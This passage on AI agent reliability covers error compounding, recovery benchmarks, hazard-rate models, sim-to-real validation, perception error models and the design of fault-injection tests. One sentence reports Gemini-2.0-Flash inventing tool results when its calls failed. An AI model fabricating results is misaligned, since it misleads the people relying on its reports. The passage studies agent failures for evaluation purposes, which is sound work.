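The loss can grow with the square of the task's length because a first mistake may put the agent in a situation that never appeared in the expert's examples, and it may then do badly at every remaining step. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the possible losses over 20 steps add up to $0.01 \times (20 + 19 + \dots + 1) = 2.1$. Over 40 steps they add up to 8.2, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the total. This is a worst case. If the agent reliably gets back to familiar situations within a few steps, the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

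In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed that a training method can limit how errors compound. The agent acts, the expert labels the situations it reached with the right actions, and the agent trains on those labels along with the earlier ones. After enough rounds, the agent's total loss over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the agent's error rate in the situations it reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards.

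This bound is linear in $T$ only if an expert can label the situations the agent encounters, the agent can learn those labels well, and a mistake can be repaired with an added loss that doesn't grow with the length of the task. If nobody can undo the mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

The training wouldn't stop the misread invoice from causing a wrong payment. Both bounds compare the agent with an expert, and an expert who saw only the figure 7,860 would also pay it. If the expert saw the paper invoice instead, they would pay 1,860, but the agent couldn't work out that figure from the parsed text.

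### Recovering from wrong steps on a computer

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUI-RobustEval, a test of how well agents recover from their own mistakes on desktop computers. The researchers collected about 1,500 failed runs from 12 agents, and experts identified the action that caused each failure. In each of the test's 1,216 cases, software replays a run up to and including the wrong action, plus up to five further steps. The agent under test then takes over, with the replayed steps in its history as if they were its own, and tries to finish the task.

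The table shows success by the number of steps after the original mistake. The last column gives the share of cases in which the agent recognized the error as soon as it took over.

| Agent | 0 steps | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Recognized the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
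| RoTS-32B | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

Success rates fell as the number of wrong steps grew, but each added step lowered them by less. Qwen3-VL-Plus's success rate fell 9.0 percentage points with the first extra wrong step, 9.2 over the next two and 3.4 over the last two. Recognizing an error was not enough to recover from it. GPT-5.1 recognized errors about as often alone as with Jedi-7B, a small model that locates where to click, but it succeeded more than twice as often with Jedi-7B.

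The paper describes the zero-step condition both as a run that stops just after the mistake and as a run with only correct steps. If the condition includes the mistake, the test has no error-free comparison, and the results in the first column already reflect some of the mistake's harm. The planted mistakes are wrong actions, but some began when an agent misread the screen, so the results don't cleanly separate perception errors from decision errors.

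Bu and colleagues also tested whether training on agents' mistakes works better than training on people's. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four sets of 100,000 examples and measured its success on GUI-RobustEval and on OSWorld, a set of 369 ordinary desktop tasks.

| Training examples | Success after an error | OSWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Human runs without corrections | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human runs, with 10% corrections of human errors | 11.5% | 16.1% |
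| Human runs, with 10% corrections of agents' errors | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agents' runs, with 10% corrections of agents' errors | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Training on corrections of agents' errors raised success after an error by 9.1 percentage points over training on human runs alone, compared with only 1.1 points for corrections of human errors. This fits the idea behind the 2011 result, that an agent needs practice in the situations that agents get into. It isn't a direct test, because the errors came from three other agents rather than the model being trained. When corrections made up 30% of the training examples, the model did worse on OSWorld than with none.

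### Earlier mistakes in the agent's history

Bu and colleagues suggest that a history of wrong steps misleads an agent about what to do next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and at every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B got almost every first step right, but by turn 15, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, the error-free share would have taken about 69 turns to fall below half.

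To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100. The models did worse as the share of errors increased. The score at each turn depended only on whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop came from new mistakes.

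Larger models handled a long history better, but not a history full of errors. But when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may explain why. Removing the old answers from the history also helped models that didn't reason first, while asking them to check their own work solved only part of the problem. Many current agents reason before they act, so earlier errors may affect them less than they affected the models that did worst.

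A wrong value can also persist when the agent makes no new mistakes, since adding the right number to a wrong total gives another wrong total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) studied this in a related counting task. After a count in the model's history was corrupted, the model kept following the wrong value until a message stated the true one. The model made no counting errors when the correct count was stated before every message, but stating it only once did not reliably correct the model.

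The correct count came from outside the model, and supplying it in real use is a separate problem. An accounts agent could restate the invoice total at every step to keep track of it, but if the parser had misread the total, the agent would keep repeating the wrong figure, 7,860.

### Tracing one wrong value forward

The mistakes in those experiments were the models' own or imitations of them. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, instead traced the effects of an error introduced from outside the model, using 1,085 matched pairs of runs from seven models. The agents used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In one run of each pair, software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London, so the agent received a correct reply to the wrong request.

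The share of runs with a wrong result rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. These figures include many runs in which the agent called no tool or its calls failed, so the wrong argument had little chance to affect the result. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and all its calls worked, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

In those 376 pairs, the agents got 277 tasks right without the planted error and failed 186 of these with it. They still succeeded on about a third of the 277, far below the 80% correction rate in the earlier example. An agent that recovered from a third of its errors would succeed about 51% of the time on a 20-step task with a 5% chance of a new error at each step.

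The agents often had the evidence they needed. When the altered call worked, 22% of the answers contained the substituted value, such as the wrong city, so the agent must have been able to see it. But across all pairs, 286 results changed from right to wrong, and in 157 of them the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

These figures don't show how often current agents recover, because even the two models that scored highest without the planted error, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are well behind today's models. The prompt also didn't tell the agents which parameters each tool accepted, which led to many failed calls. The planted error barely lowered the scores of two models, mainly because they seldom completed a tool call. Gemini-2.0-Flash made no successful call in 165 of its 175 altered runs and often invented a result instead, so the small drop in its score doesn't show that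 it was robust.

The measured harm also depended on how Gurram scored the answers. The main results come from a program that recomputes the right answer from the simulated tools. A panel of three language models scored the same pairs and found that errors rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The panel compared each answer with a reference text that described the task but didn't contain the answer, so it often couldn't tell whether a reported temperature was right.

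Earlier versions of the paper gave a probability of about 0.62 that a wrong argument would lead to a wrong answer. Gurram has withdrawn that figure because the old method mostly selected runs in which the agent's own malformed calls had failed. In most of those runs, the planted value never reached a tool, so the figure mixed the agents' own errors with the upstream error it was meant to measure.

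### Errors that become fixed before planning

An agent may be able to correct an early error while it still has the evidence, but not after a later component has treated one interpretation as fact. *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with stacks of blocks. A model saw each scene from the front and the side, with some blocks partly hidden, and had to plan the moves that would turn a starting arrangement into a goal arrangement. One wrong judgment about which block rested on which could invalidate the plan.

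They compared three ways of dividing the work. In the first, a model produced the plan directly from the images. In the second, the model converted both views into one formal description, which a conventional planning program then used. In the third, the model described each view separately, and another program combined the descriptions before planning began.

| Model | Model does everything | Model combines the views | Program combines the views |
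|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1% | 0% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 71% | 100% |

*Valid plans for scenes with ambiguous depth.*

The separate descriptions disagreed on 31% of block placements, and one of the two was always right. When Gemma and Qwen had to combine the views themselves, they chose the right placement only 50% to 61% of the time. Gemini chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but its errors still compound over several choices. Four independent choices at 92% accuracy would all be right only 72% of the time, which is close to Gemini's share of valid plans.

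Handing the formal description to a reliable planning program didn't help, because the program had no images to check the description against. The program that combined the views had both sets of claims and gave more weight to those involving blocks whose neighbors weren't in dispute. Without that extra weight, success fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. This program also relied on rules specific to stacked blocks, and one for ordinary documents or household scenes would be harder to write. Writing similar rules into the prompts for Gemma and Qwen raised their success to no more than 3%.

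In scenes with 100 blocks, assuming that errors are independent gives a misleading estimate. Gemini recovered 98.9% of the placements using the third method. If its misses were independent, it would recover all 200 placements in a starting scene and a goal scene only about 11% of the time, but 84% of its plans were valid. The misses must have been concentrated in a few scenes, much as reusing a misreading concentrates errors in a few tasks.

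### Constant risk and the half-life

If an agent faced the same risk at every step, its success would halve each time a task grew by a fixed amount. The research organization METR measures the length of software tasks by the time people need to do them, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this length works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

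$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $h$ is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks.

This one-parameter curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's two-parameter curve. It predicts that an agent reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as those on which it reaches 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks had to be between a sixth and a quarter as long. Constant risk was therefore a fair approximation, but agents failed more often on short tasks than it predicted.

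In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the hypothesis of constant risk in February 2026. New fits to METR's data used a Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, which lets the risk of failure change with time. Risk is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, which suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has kept going.

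But a curve drawn across many tasks can fall this way even if risk never changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 10% risk at every step. Average success is 56% on 20-step tasks and 51% on 40-step tasks. Risk seems to almost disappear after step 20 because most of the risky tasks have already failed by then. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

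Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's results can't rule out constant risk within each task. METR fits the curve $S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^\beta)$. If $\beta$ is at most 1, a mixture of tasks that each have constant risk can produce exactly the same curve, and so can tasks in which risk rises. $\beta$ is at most 1 when the task length at which an agent reaches 50% success is at least four times the length at which it reaches 80%. METR's ratio is four to six, which counts against one half-life for all tasks, but not against constant risk within each task.

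### Whether risk changes within a task

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's failures are random or concentrated in certain tasks. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving every one-hour task, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solved half of the tasks and never solved the others, both runs would succeed 50% of the time. Zhao cites an analysis in which all the runs of a task had the same result in 83% of METR's cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Tasks therefore differ a good deal in difficulty, and retrying a failed task often won't help.

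Zhao used this agreement to estimate how risk changes after allowing for difficulty. If risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. For the leading models in METR's newer data, the median estimate was that both runs succeed as often as one run of a task of only about 1.4 hours, which suggests rising risk. None of Zhao's main analyses clearly showed falling risk, but the evidence for rising risk in the newer data disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed.

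These estimates also assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answered, got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs. When the chain had 48 steps, it got the same first 24 right in only 573 runs, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 points.

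Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the effect in both models. The inputs were correct throughout, so these were the models' own errors. In one experiment, Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task. Its error rate returned to about the level of a short chain. Like the repeated statements of the count, this shows that a verified intermediate value can stop errors from building up, but not where an agent would get one.

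Constant risk is a useful first approximation for tasks near the length an agent completes half the time, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that risk stays constant within a task. Risk per step rose in Sinha and colleagues' experiment and depended on the length of the whole task in Zhao's. The approximation is also unreliable when a company needs very few failures. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 in the length of task they predict an agent can complete 99% of the time.

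None of these fits separates upstream errors from the agent's own, and upstream errors can change the curve differently depending on when they occur. Suppose an agent's own mistakes give it a half-life of one hour. If it also has a 5% chance of misreading a document at the start and can't recover from the error, its success rate falls by 5% in relative terms at every task length, which takes it from 50% to 47.5% on one-hour tasks. If its tools instead can fail at any point in the task, often enough to give it a one-hour half-life by themselves, the two failure rates add. The half-life drops to 30 minutes, and the agent completes 25% of one-hour tasks.

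## How realistic a test has to be

How realistic a test has to be depends on what the tester wants to learn, because a condition that matters for one question may not matter for another. A test's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the conditions of use that affect the result.

To predict how often its accounts agent will succeed, a company needs a test with the same mix of invoices and the same kinds and rates of parser errors as in real use, and a scoring rule that matches what the company would call a success. A test for ranking two agents can be less realistic, because only the order of their scores has to be right.

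To find failures, the tester only needs errors that can really happen, however rare. If an invoice parser misreads 1,860 as 7,860 once in 10,000 invoices, a realistic trial with 200 invoices will almost certainly miss the error, so it is better to plant it. To find the cause of a failure, the tester needs control over the inputs more than realism. For example, the tester can rerun a failed payment with the correct total to see whether the misreading caused the failure.

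### Checking a simulator against reality

Robotics researchers can check a simulator directly by running the same agents in it and on a real robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed a standard way to do this. They argued for judging a simulator by whether the agents that perform better in simulation also perform better in reality, not by how lifelike it looks.

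They scanned a lab, built a virtual copy of it and had nine navigation models drive to given points in both. If $x_i$ is model $i$'s success rate in simulation and $y_i$ its success rate in the lab, the check is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

The correlation between simulated and real scores is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line when the scores are plotted against each other, and near 0 if the simulated scores don't help predict the real ones.

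With the simulator settings from a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.18. The main reason was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit. The models had learned to use this to take shortcuts, but the real robot stopped on contact. After Kadian and colleagues changed a few settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. On a score that also rewards short paths, the simulator ranked 5 of 36 pairs of models in the wrong order, down from 9. The researchers searched for the settings that gave the highest correlation for these nine models, so the correlation might be lower for others.

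The real-world runs were also idealized, so the high correlation applies to a robot with unusually good perception. The simulator gave the models their exact position, which no ordinary indoor sensor can provide. Kadian and colleagues therefore replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner, which cut the average position error from about 40 centimeters to 7. A run succeeded only if the robot stopped within 20 centimeters of the goal, so the robot would probably have failed much more often with its standard sensors.

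A high correlation can also hide large errors in the predicted rates. Suppose three robots succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time in reality, and 50%, 30% and 35% in simulation. The correlation is 0.91, although the simulated rates are far too low and the second and third robots are in the wrong order. Researchers therefore also use other measures. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on a simulator for surgical robots, uses the mean bias error, which is the average of simulated minus real success. In the three-robot example, it is about −27 percentage points.

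*SimFoundry* (2026) describes a measure of ranking errors called the mean maximum rank violation. For each robot, the tester finds the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it and takes the largest difference in real success between that robot and any of them. The tester then averages these differences over all robots. In the example, this gives $(0 + 5 + 5)/3 \approx 3.3$ points. The value is low because the two misplaced robots have nearly equal success in reality.

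Recent simulators are often better at ranking policies, the trained programs that control a robot, than at predicting their success rates. *DREAM* (2026) compares three policies on two tasks. The simulator ranked them correctly on both, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success. But simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. With only three policies, a random guess would also give the right order on a task one time in six.

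The meaning of a correlation depends on what its data points represent. *X2Real* (2026) reports correlations between simulated and real results of 0.96 for general tasks and 0.84 overall, but these appear to compare one policy's results across several tasks. If so, they show that the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for that policy, not which of two policies is better. In one task, the policy succeeded in every real attempt and 80% of simulated ones, but behaved differently in the two settings.

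A test that measures success accurately may not measure safety accurately. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot arms on household tasks with safety rules. Between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a rule, and two policies with almost the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often their successful runs did so. The paper describes the agreement between its simulator and a physical robot as partial.

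These checks take a lot of work because someone has to recreate each scene in the real world. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) reports one for a single task. The real-world results can also be uncertain. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used 16 to 27 attempts for each version of a policy. With 20 attempts, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way.

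For a software agent, the equivalent check is to compare test scores with success on a sample of real work. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from real sessions between developers and agents. This should make the tasks more typical, but before using its scores as predictions, a company would still have to compare them with results from its own tasks.

### Why the kind of error can matter more than its size

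A test with the right number of errors can still mislead if they are the wrong kind. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) explains why, using the example of a self-driving car and a traffic cone.

A 2-meter-wide car is driving down the middle of a 6-meter-wide road. A cone stands 2 to 3 meters left of the center, out of the car's path, but the perception software places it 0 to 1 meter left. Driving on has a value of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 otherwise. Braking hard always has a value of −5. Driving on is better by 5 given the cone's true position, but braking is better by 5 given the perceived one, so the car brakes unnecessarily.

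If the software had instead placed the cone 2 to 3 meters to the right, the error would have been 5 meters instead of 2. But the car would still have driven on, and its estimate of each action's value would still have been correct.

Li and Yang express this difference mathematically. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the perceived probability minus the true probability at each possible position of the cone, and let $\Delta U$ be the value of the right action minus that of the alternative. The error changes the car's preference for the right action by

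$$\Delta\xi = \langle \Delta\mu, \Delta U \rangle,$$

which means multiplying the two at every position and adding up the results. In the first case, the error adds probability where $\Delta U$ is −5 and removes it where $\Delta U$ is +5, so the preference changes by −10, from +5 to −5. In the second, it adds and removes probability where $\Delta U$ is +5, so the changes cancel.

Any error is then the sum of a planning-critical part, which is proportional to $\Delta U$ and changes the preference, and a planning-invariant part, which does not affect it. In Li and Yang's example, the planning-critical part accounts for only a third of the error's squared size but still reverses the decision.

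An error can even favor the right action. If the cone is within 1.5 meters of the center, braking is better by about 1.7. If the software wrongly narrows that range to 0.5 meters, braking seems better by 5, so the car still brakes, with more confidence.

A large change in behavior also doesn't necessarily cause a large harm. A car that takes a long detour around a cone that isn't there only loses some time, but a slight swerve into a real cone causes a collision. A count of changed steps, like the one in RealGUINoise, is therefore a poor measure of damage.

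The harm a perception error causes also depends on the agent. Li and Yang considered a car that brakes gently and needs about 30 meters to stop. If it fails to see an obstacle 20 meters ahead, the error makes little difference, because the car would have hit the obstacle anyway. But missing an obstacle at 30 meters causes a collision that the car could just have avoided. Some standard measures treat missing the closer obstacle as the worse error.

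Li and Yang tested their measure by asking ten drivers which of two real perception errors was worse. The drivers sided with the measure over a conventional detection score 82% of the time, but over an earlier measure based on changes in the car's planned path only 61% of the time. The method also needs a numerical value for every action in every situation, which a language-model agent usually doesn't have. A tester can still rerun a task with different errors and see which change the outcome.

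The invoice shows the same pattern. An agent that misreads 1,860 euros as 7,860 pays the wrong amount, because 7,860 is below the amount that requires a manager's signature. If it read 78,600 instead, the payment might need a signature, and the manager would probably notice the error. A test that added only errors this large could make the agent look safer than it is.

### Models of perception errors

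A simulated test scene may not include camera images for a real perception system to process. A perception error model instead turns the true scene into the flawed description that a particular system would give. Its errors should follow the same patterns as the real system's, rather than occur at random as PRISM's misses do.

In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) built a model of perception errors for self-driving cars. They ran a real object detector on recorded drives in which people had already labeled the objects, so each true scene was paired with the detector's flawed list. They then trained a neural network to produce the flawed list from the true objects and a map.

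The network starts with one slot for each true object, which it can move, alter or drop, and 128 spare slots for false detections. It processes all the slots together, so an error in one can depend on its neighbors. For example, it can list the same car twice or list a whole group of parked cars as facing the wrong way. Random numbers select among plausible error patterns, so one scene can produce many different lists.

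The table shows how far three error models were from the real errors of a detector called DETR3D. Lower is better.

| Error model | Precision | Position | Orientation | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random noise in every scene | 0.082 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.601 |
| Noise that depends on each object separately | 0.061 | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.204 |
| EMPERROR | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.133 |

Most of the improvement in position and orientation came from letting the noise depend on the object. EMPERROR then improved on nearly all the simpler models' results for three detectors, although one simpler model imitated orientation errors slightly better for two of those detectors.

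Hanselmann and colleagues also fed the errors to a planner, the program that chooses the car's path. The planned path led to a collision in 3.20% of scenes with the output of another detector, BEVFormer, and in 3.36% with EMPERROR's most typical errors for that detector. The match is encouraging, but they don't report the collision rate when the planner is given the true objects. If that rate were also about 3.3%, perception errors would have had little effect, and almost any mild error model would have matched. They also didn't run the planner on the simpler models' errors, so it isn't clear whether the more faithful model leads to different conclusions about the planner.

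They then searched for the errors most likely to cause a collision, while keeping them within the range that EMPERROR considers plausible. This raised the rate from 3.36% to 6.20%, which they describe as an 85% increase. The search is a good way to find failures, but it doesn't predict how often they will happen. Neither does AgentNoiseBench's noise, which its developers tuned against one model.

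A tester who has the original input can run the real perception system on it instead of using an error model. Zhang and colleagues did this for documents by distorting page images and running ordinary parsers on them.

### Designing a fair test of faults

Ivry and colleagues illustrate their test procedure, TRACE, with made-up results for an agent that might mishear "fifteen Oak Street" as "fifty Oak Street." The task is to end up with exactly one order, for delivery to fifteen Oak Street. The agent may not guess the number, and it may not place a wrong order, even if it later cancels that order.

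The tester copies a recording of the request and replaces the word "fifteen" in the copy with silence. The tester uses silence because noise might leave the word understandable. With the number completely removed, the agent should ask for it. The tester also checks that nothing else in the recording or the agent's records reveals the number. The same agent then handles both versions in fresh conversations with the same settings, and the simulated customer follows the same rules in both.

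| Hypothetical results for ten recordings | Original | "Fifteen" removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order in place at the end | 10 | 8 |
| Agent broke a rule | 1 | 2 |
| Success (correct order, no broken rule) | 9 | 6 |
| Average extra turns for the customer | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Success falls from 90% to 60% when the number is removed from the audio. If the tester checked only the final order, success would fall from 100% to 80%, and the tester would miss two problems. With the number removed, the agent twice guessed "fifteen" and happened to be right. With the original audio, it once sent a package to the wrong address before correcting the order. In real use, the wrong order might have shipped before the agent cancelled it, so a fair score has to count actions that the agent later undoes.

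In the other two failures with the number removed, the agent asked for the number, but the customer refused to continue. No agent could have completed these orders without guessing, so the fault was unrecoverable. The tester should report these cases separately, because unrecoverable faults matter for predicting success in use but not for comparing agents.

Ten pairs would also be too few. If the audio changed the result in only three pairs, and made it worse in all three, chance alone would produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time.

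The number of pairs a test needs depends heavily on ordinary variation in the results. Suppose an error lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points. If 5% of tasks change from success to failure and none change the other way, about 73 pairs are enough for the drop to exceed the usual margin of error. If 15% get worse and 10% get better, the drop is the same but the test needs about 380 pairs. Running each version several times and averaging the results reduces this variation. Repeating the clean version also shows how often the agent's result changes when the test stays the same.

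The kinds of error a test simulates should come from records of actual use, but logs miss most silent failures. When an agent processes invoices, for example, the log records a timeout but doesn't flag a misread total, because it looks like any other total. Measuring silent failures requires comparing a sample of parsed invoices with the originals. Even if a sample of 300 contains no misread totals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

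The test itself doesn't have to reproduce these rates. If 2% of invoices have a misread total, 500 realistic tasks will include only about ten. The tester can instead plant the error in hundreds of tasks and adjust for its real frequency afterwards. With several kinds of fault, the earlier formula becomes

$$\text{end-to-end success} = q\,s + \sum_k p_k\,r_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of tasks with fault $k$ and $r_k$ is the success rate on those tasks.

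Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of clean tasks, 85% of tasks with a timeout and 20% of tasks with a misread total. If 8% of tasks have a timeout and 2% have a misread total, its overall success rate is 88.2%. Timeouts lower the rate by 0.4 percentage points and misread totals lower it by 1.4, although timeouts are four times as common. This calculation assumes that each task has at most one fault. Combinations of faults need their own tests because their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

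### Realistic workspaces without a clean version

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) instead made the whole environment realistic. They grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by topic and used the groups to design 100 everyday tasks. In the 90 tasks that a language model grades, the agent starts with a median of 188 files, such as emails, receipts and saved web pages. Some of these files are out of date or contradict each other. The agent has to meet every requirement to pass.

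The test covered 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 62.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 1.1 percentage points of it. These figures are probably a better guide to everyday success than scores from tidy workspaces. But the tasks have no versions without the outdated and conflicting files, so the results don't show how much those files lowered the scores. GPT-6 Astra might have scored 65% or 90% without them.

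One task shows the risk of guessing why agents fail. The agent has to choose a restaurant for a group, but a saved listing shows one restaurant as open when it is closed for a private event, and another has two branches with the same name. These conflicting records rarely led agents to the wrong choice, since 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant. Only 26% of attempts passed, and most of the failures (518) came solely from not naming the files that supported the choice.

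A clean version would keep the request and the scoring but remove the outdated listing and the second branch. Some models would be cheap to run on it. Koc and colleagues estimate that GPT-6.1 Sol costs $0.19 per attempt, so three attempts at each of 100 clean tasks would cost about $57, excluding grading. Preparing the clean workspaces would probably cost more.

ShellBench also shows that a test has to reproduce the harness an agent will run in. Among the five best models, changing the harness typically moved a model's score by 9.6 percentage points, more than the typical 7.9-point gap between the best and worst of the five in the same harness. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in a harness called Pi and trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code. A company choosing between these models should test them in the harness it will use, even if the tasks are less realistic.

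### Errors in the tests themselves

A realistic task is often harder to grade, because there are more acceptable ways to complete it. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol grades most of the tasks. When people checked a sample of its decisions on individual requirements, they confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 failures. For safety requirements, they confirmed 10 of 17 failures. One wrongly failed requirement is enough to fail a whole task, so some of the tasks recorded as failures were probably successes.

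The grader may also make agents look less consistent than they are. GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but passed only 48.8% all three times. Koc (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of this variation may come from the grading.

Tests with simpler environments have similar problems. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tests of tool use and disagreed with the official result in 92 of the runs (18.5%).

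| Test | Runs reviewed | Official result wrong |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL V4 | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 30.5% |

In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grading program checked for "1628", which included the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing the returns. The program counted this as a success because the database was supposed to stay unchanged.

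Matched pairs provide some protection against grading errors. If the grader's error rates are the same with and without faults, the errors shrink the measured drop in pass rate but don't create one. Suppose the grader fails a share $a$ of the runs that should pass and passes a share $b$ of those that should fail. The measured drop is then $(1 - a - b)$ times the real one. If both shares are 10%, a real drop of 20 percentage points appears as 16.

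A grader may wrongly pass a larger share of runs with faulty tools than of runs with working ones. Faulty tools can make an agent give up before it changes anything, and a grader that accepts an unchanged database would count some of those runs as successes. The measured drop in success rate would then be too small by an unknown amount. Vaghasiya and colleagues' review took about 11 minutes of expert time per run, so reviewing 50 runs of each kind would take about 18 hours.

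In 23 runs of LiveMCPBench with the same model and settings, scores averaged 69.4% and ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Their standard deviation was 5.4 percentage points, close to the 4.7 expected if each of the 95 tasks had an independent 69.4% chance of success. Both the agent and the grader varied between runs, so the experiment doesn't show which contributed more to the spread.

### The cheapest adequate test

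If one agent leads another by a large enough margin on a clean test, that test is enough to choose between them. When both agents receive correct input in the same share $q$ of tasks, the lead has to exceed $(1-q)/q$, or about 5 percentage points if $q$ is 95%. The table gives the cheapest adequate test for each purpose.

| Purpose | What has to match use | Cheapest adequate test |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the cause of a failure | The failed task, the agent and its harness | Rerun the task several times with the faulty input and several times with the correct one |
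| Find possible failures | Errors that can really occur, at any rate | Plant the most harmful plausible errors in a small set of tasks |
| Choose between agents that are far apart | The tasks and the harness | A clean test, if the lead exceeds $(1-q)/q$ |
| Choose between agents that are close | The tasks, the harness and the main kinds of error, with rough rates | Matched pairs with recoverable faults, run repeatedly |
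| Measure what one kind of error costs | The tasks and that kind of error | Matched pairs that differ only in that error |
| Predict the success rate in use | The tasks, the harness, the kinds and rates of error, and the definition of success | Matched pairs weighted by measured error rates, including unrecoverable faults, then a check on a sample of real tasks |
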